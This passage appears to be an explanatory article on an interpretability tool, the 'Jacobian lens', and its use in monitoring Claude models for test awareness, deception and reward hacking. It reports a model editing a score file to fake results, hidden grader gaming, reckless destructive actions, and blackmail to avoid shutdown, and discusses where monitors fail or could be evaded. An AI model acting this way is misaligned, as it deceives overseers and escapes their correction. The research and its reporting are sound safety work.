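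About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. To test whether it matters more than its size suggests, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into its J-space part and the rest, gave both the same strength, and swapped one at a time for the matching part of another concept's representation. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the other part.

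In two-hop questions, swapping the J-space part of the bridge entity's representation produced the matching new answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation did so 28 percent of the time, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing in response. Deleting the strongest J-space contents over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests. On mathematics problems, the deletion reduced accuracy much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Claude seems to use a chain of thought to do work it would otherwise do in the J-space, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read that work when it isn't written down.

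However, Claude can use information that never enters the J-space. When it continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The lens may therefore miss anything a model does as automatically as breaking a line.

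### Activation readings in Claude's safety assessments

In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with several such tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, including attribution graphs and models trained to answer questions about activations. The Jacobian lens was later useful on a transcript from that assessment, in which Claude was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as Claude decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

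By April, Anthropic was also automatically checking samples of training transcripts. The checks used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Section 4b* of an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same digest, describes a feature for guilt and shame that was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

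Anthropic also used that card to report how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the digest, puts the share of test transcripts with private suspicion at about 29 percent and gives these figures for individual turns:

| Signs that the model thinks it is in a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In activations only | 6.5% |
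| In text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model openly wrote about suspicion in 1.1 percent of turns, while its activations clearly showed suspicion in 6.8 percent. Only 0.3 percent of turns had both. The activation readings therefore found much suspicion that the text left out, but they are a poor substitute for reading the text because they missed most of the suspicion the model wrote about.

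In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and that its activations showed it knew these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card, reports hidden grader awareness, meaning signs that the model is thinking about how its work will be scored, in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. It describes 6 percent as actively exploitative. The model almost never wrote any of this down. Suppressing the awareness changed how the model presented its work, apparently more than it changed the code.

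In a later card, Anthropic reported that tests could largely be told apart from real use in Claude Sonnet 5's activations, but that this difference had only modest effects on the model's behavior. But the company has grown more concerned about written reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

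### From one prompt to millions

Once researchers have a suspicious transcript, they can test whether what the lens shows affects the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model's suspicion was therefore part of the reason it had not attempted blackmail. The test required a hand-picked list of words and 30 runs of each of six prompts with the directions removed.

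A developer can't run such tests on every conversation, and readings without them are ambiguous. Words like "fake", "fraud" and "poison" also appeared throughout the lens readings when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognized that someone had planted false search results. An alarm set to those words would have gone off because the model was being careful. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a blog post by jaisood, makes a similar point about a more expressive tool, which translates an activation into text and checks the translation by reconstructing the activation from it. The translation can name an influence on the model without showing whether that influence changed the outcome.

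False alarms become a serious problem when misbehavior is rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 contains a hidden harmful plan, and a tool flags 90 percent of those runs and 1 percent of all others. In a million runs, it would catch nine of the ten harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Some evidence suggests that real false-alarm rates can be low. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translation tool detected awareness of being tested on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. False alarms about testing therefore affected less than 1 percent of that traffic, but a tool may do worse at detecting deception, which has fewer confirmed examples to check against.

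The Jacobian lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so its users have less need to know in advance what to look for than users of a classifier trained on one concept. Someone still has to decide which words matter. In one test, Anthropic secretly trained a model to please a flawed grader. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in that model, even on unrelated questions, and never in a normal model. But the researchers already knew about the training, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked two such ordinary words. The lens also may not clearly show a concept that has no one-word name.

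Once a developer has calculated the lens's matrices, applying it takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so computation isn't the main obstacle. Methods that describe an activation in full sentences take substantially more computation, and their descriptions may include false details. A developer could run the lens on every transcript and use these methods only on the ones the lens flags. If the model is closed, only its developer can use either kind of method.

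It's also unclear how well any of these tools would work on a model that was trying to evade them. So far, Claude seems to have less control over its activations than over its text. When Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence perfectly, but the bridge still appeared in the lens. The same happened in nearly every trial with 40 concepts. However, each trial used a single instruction, and nobody had trained the model to hide its thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, partly because training might reinforce a harmful behavior until it became automatic and bypassed the J-space.
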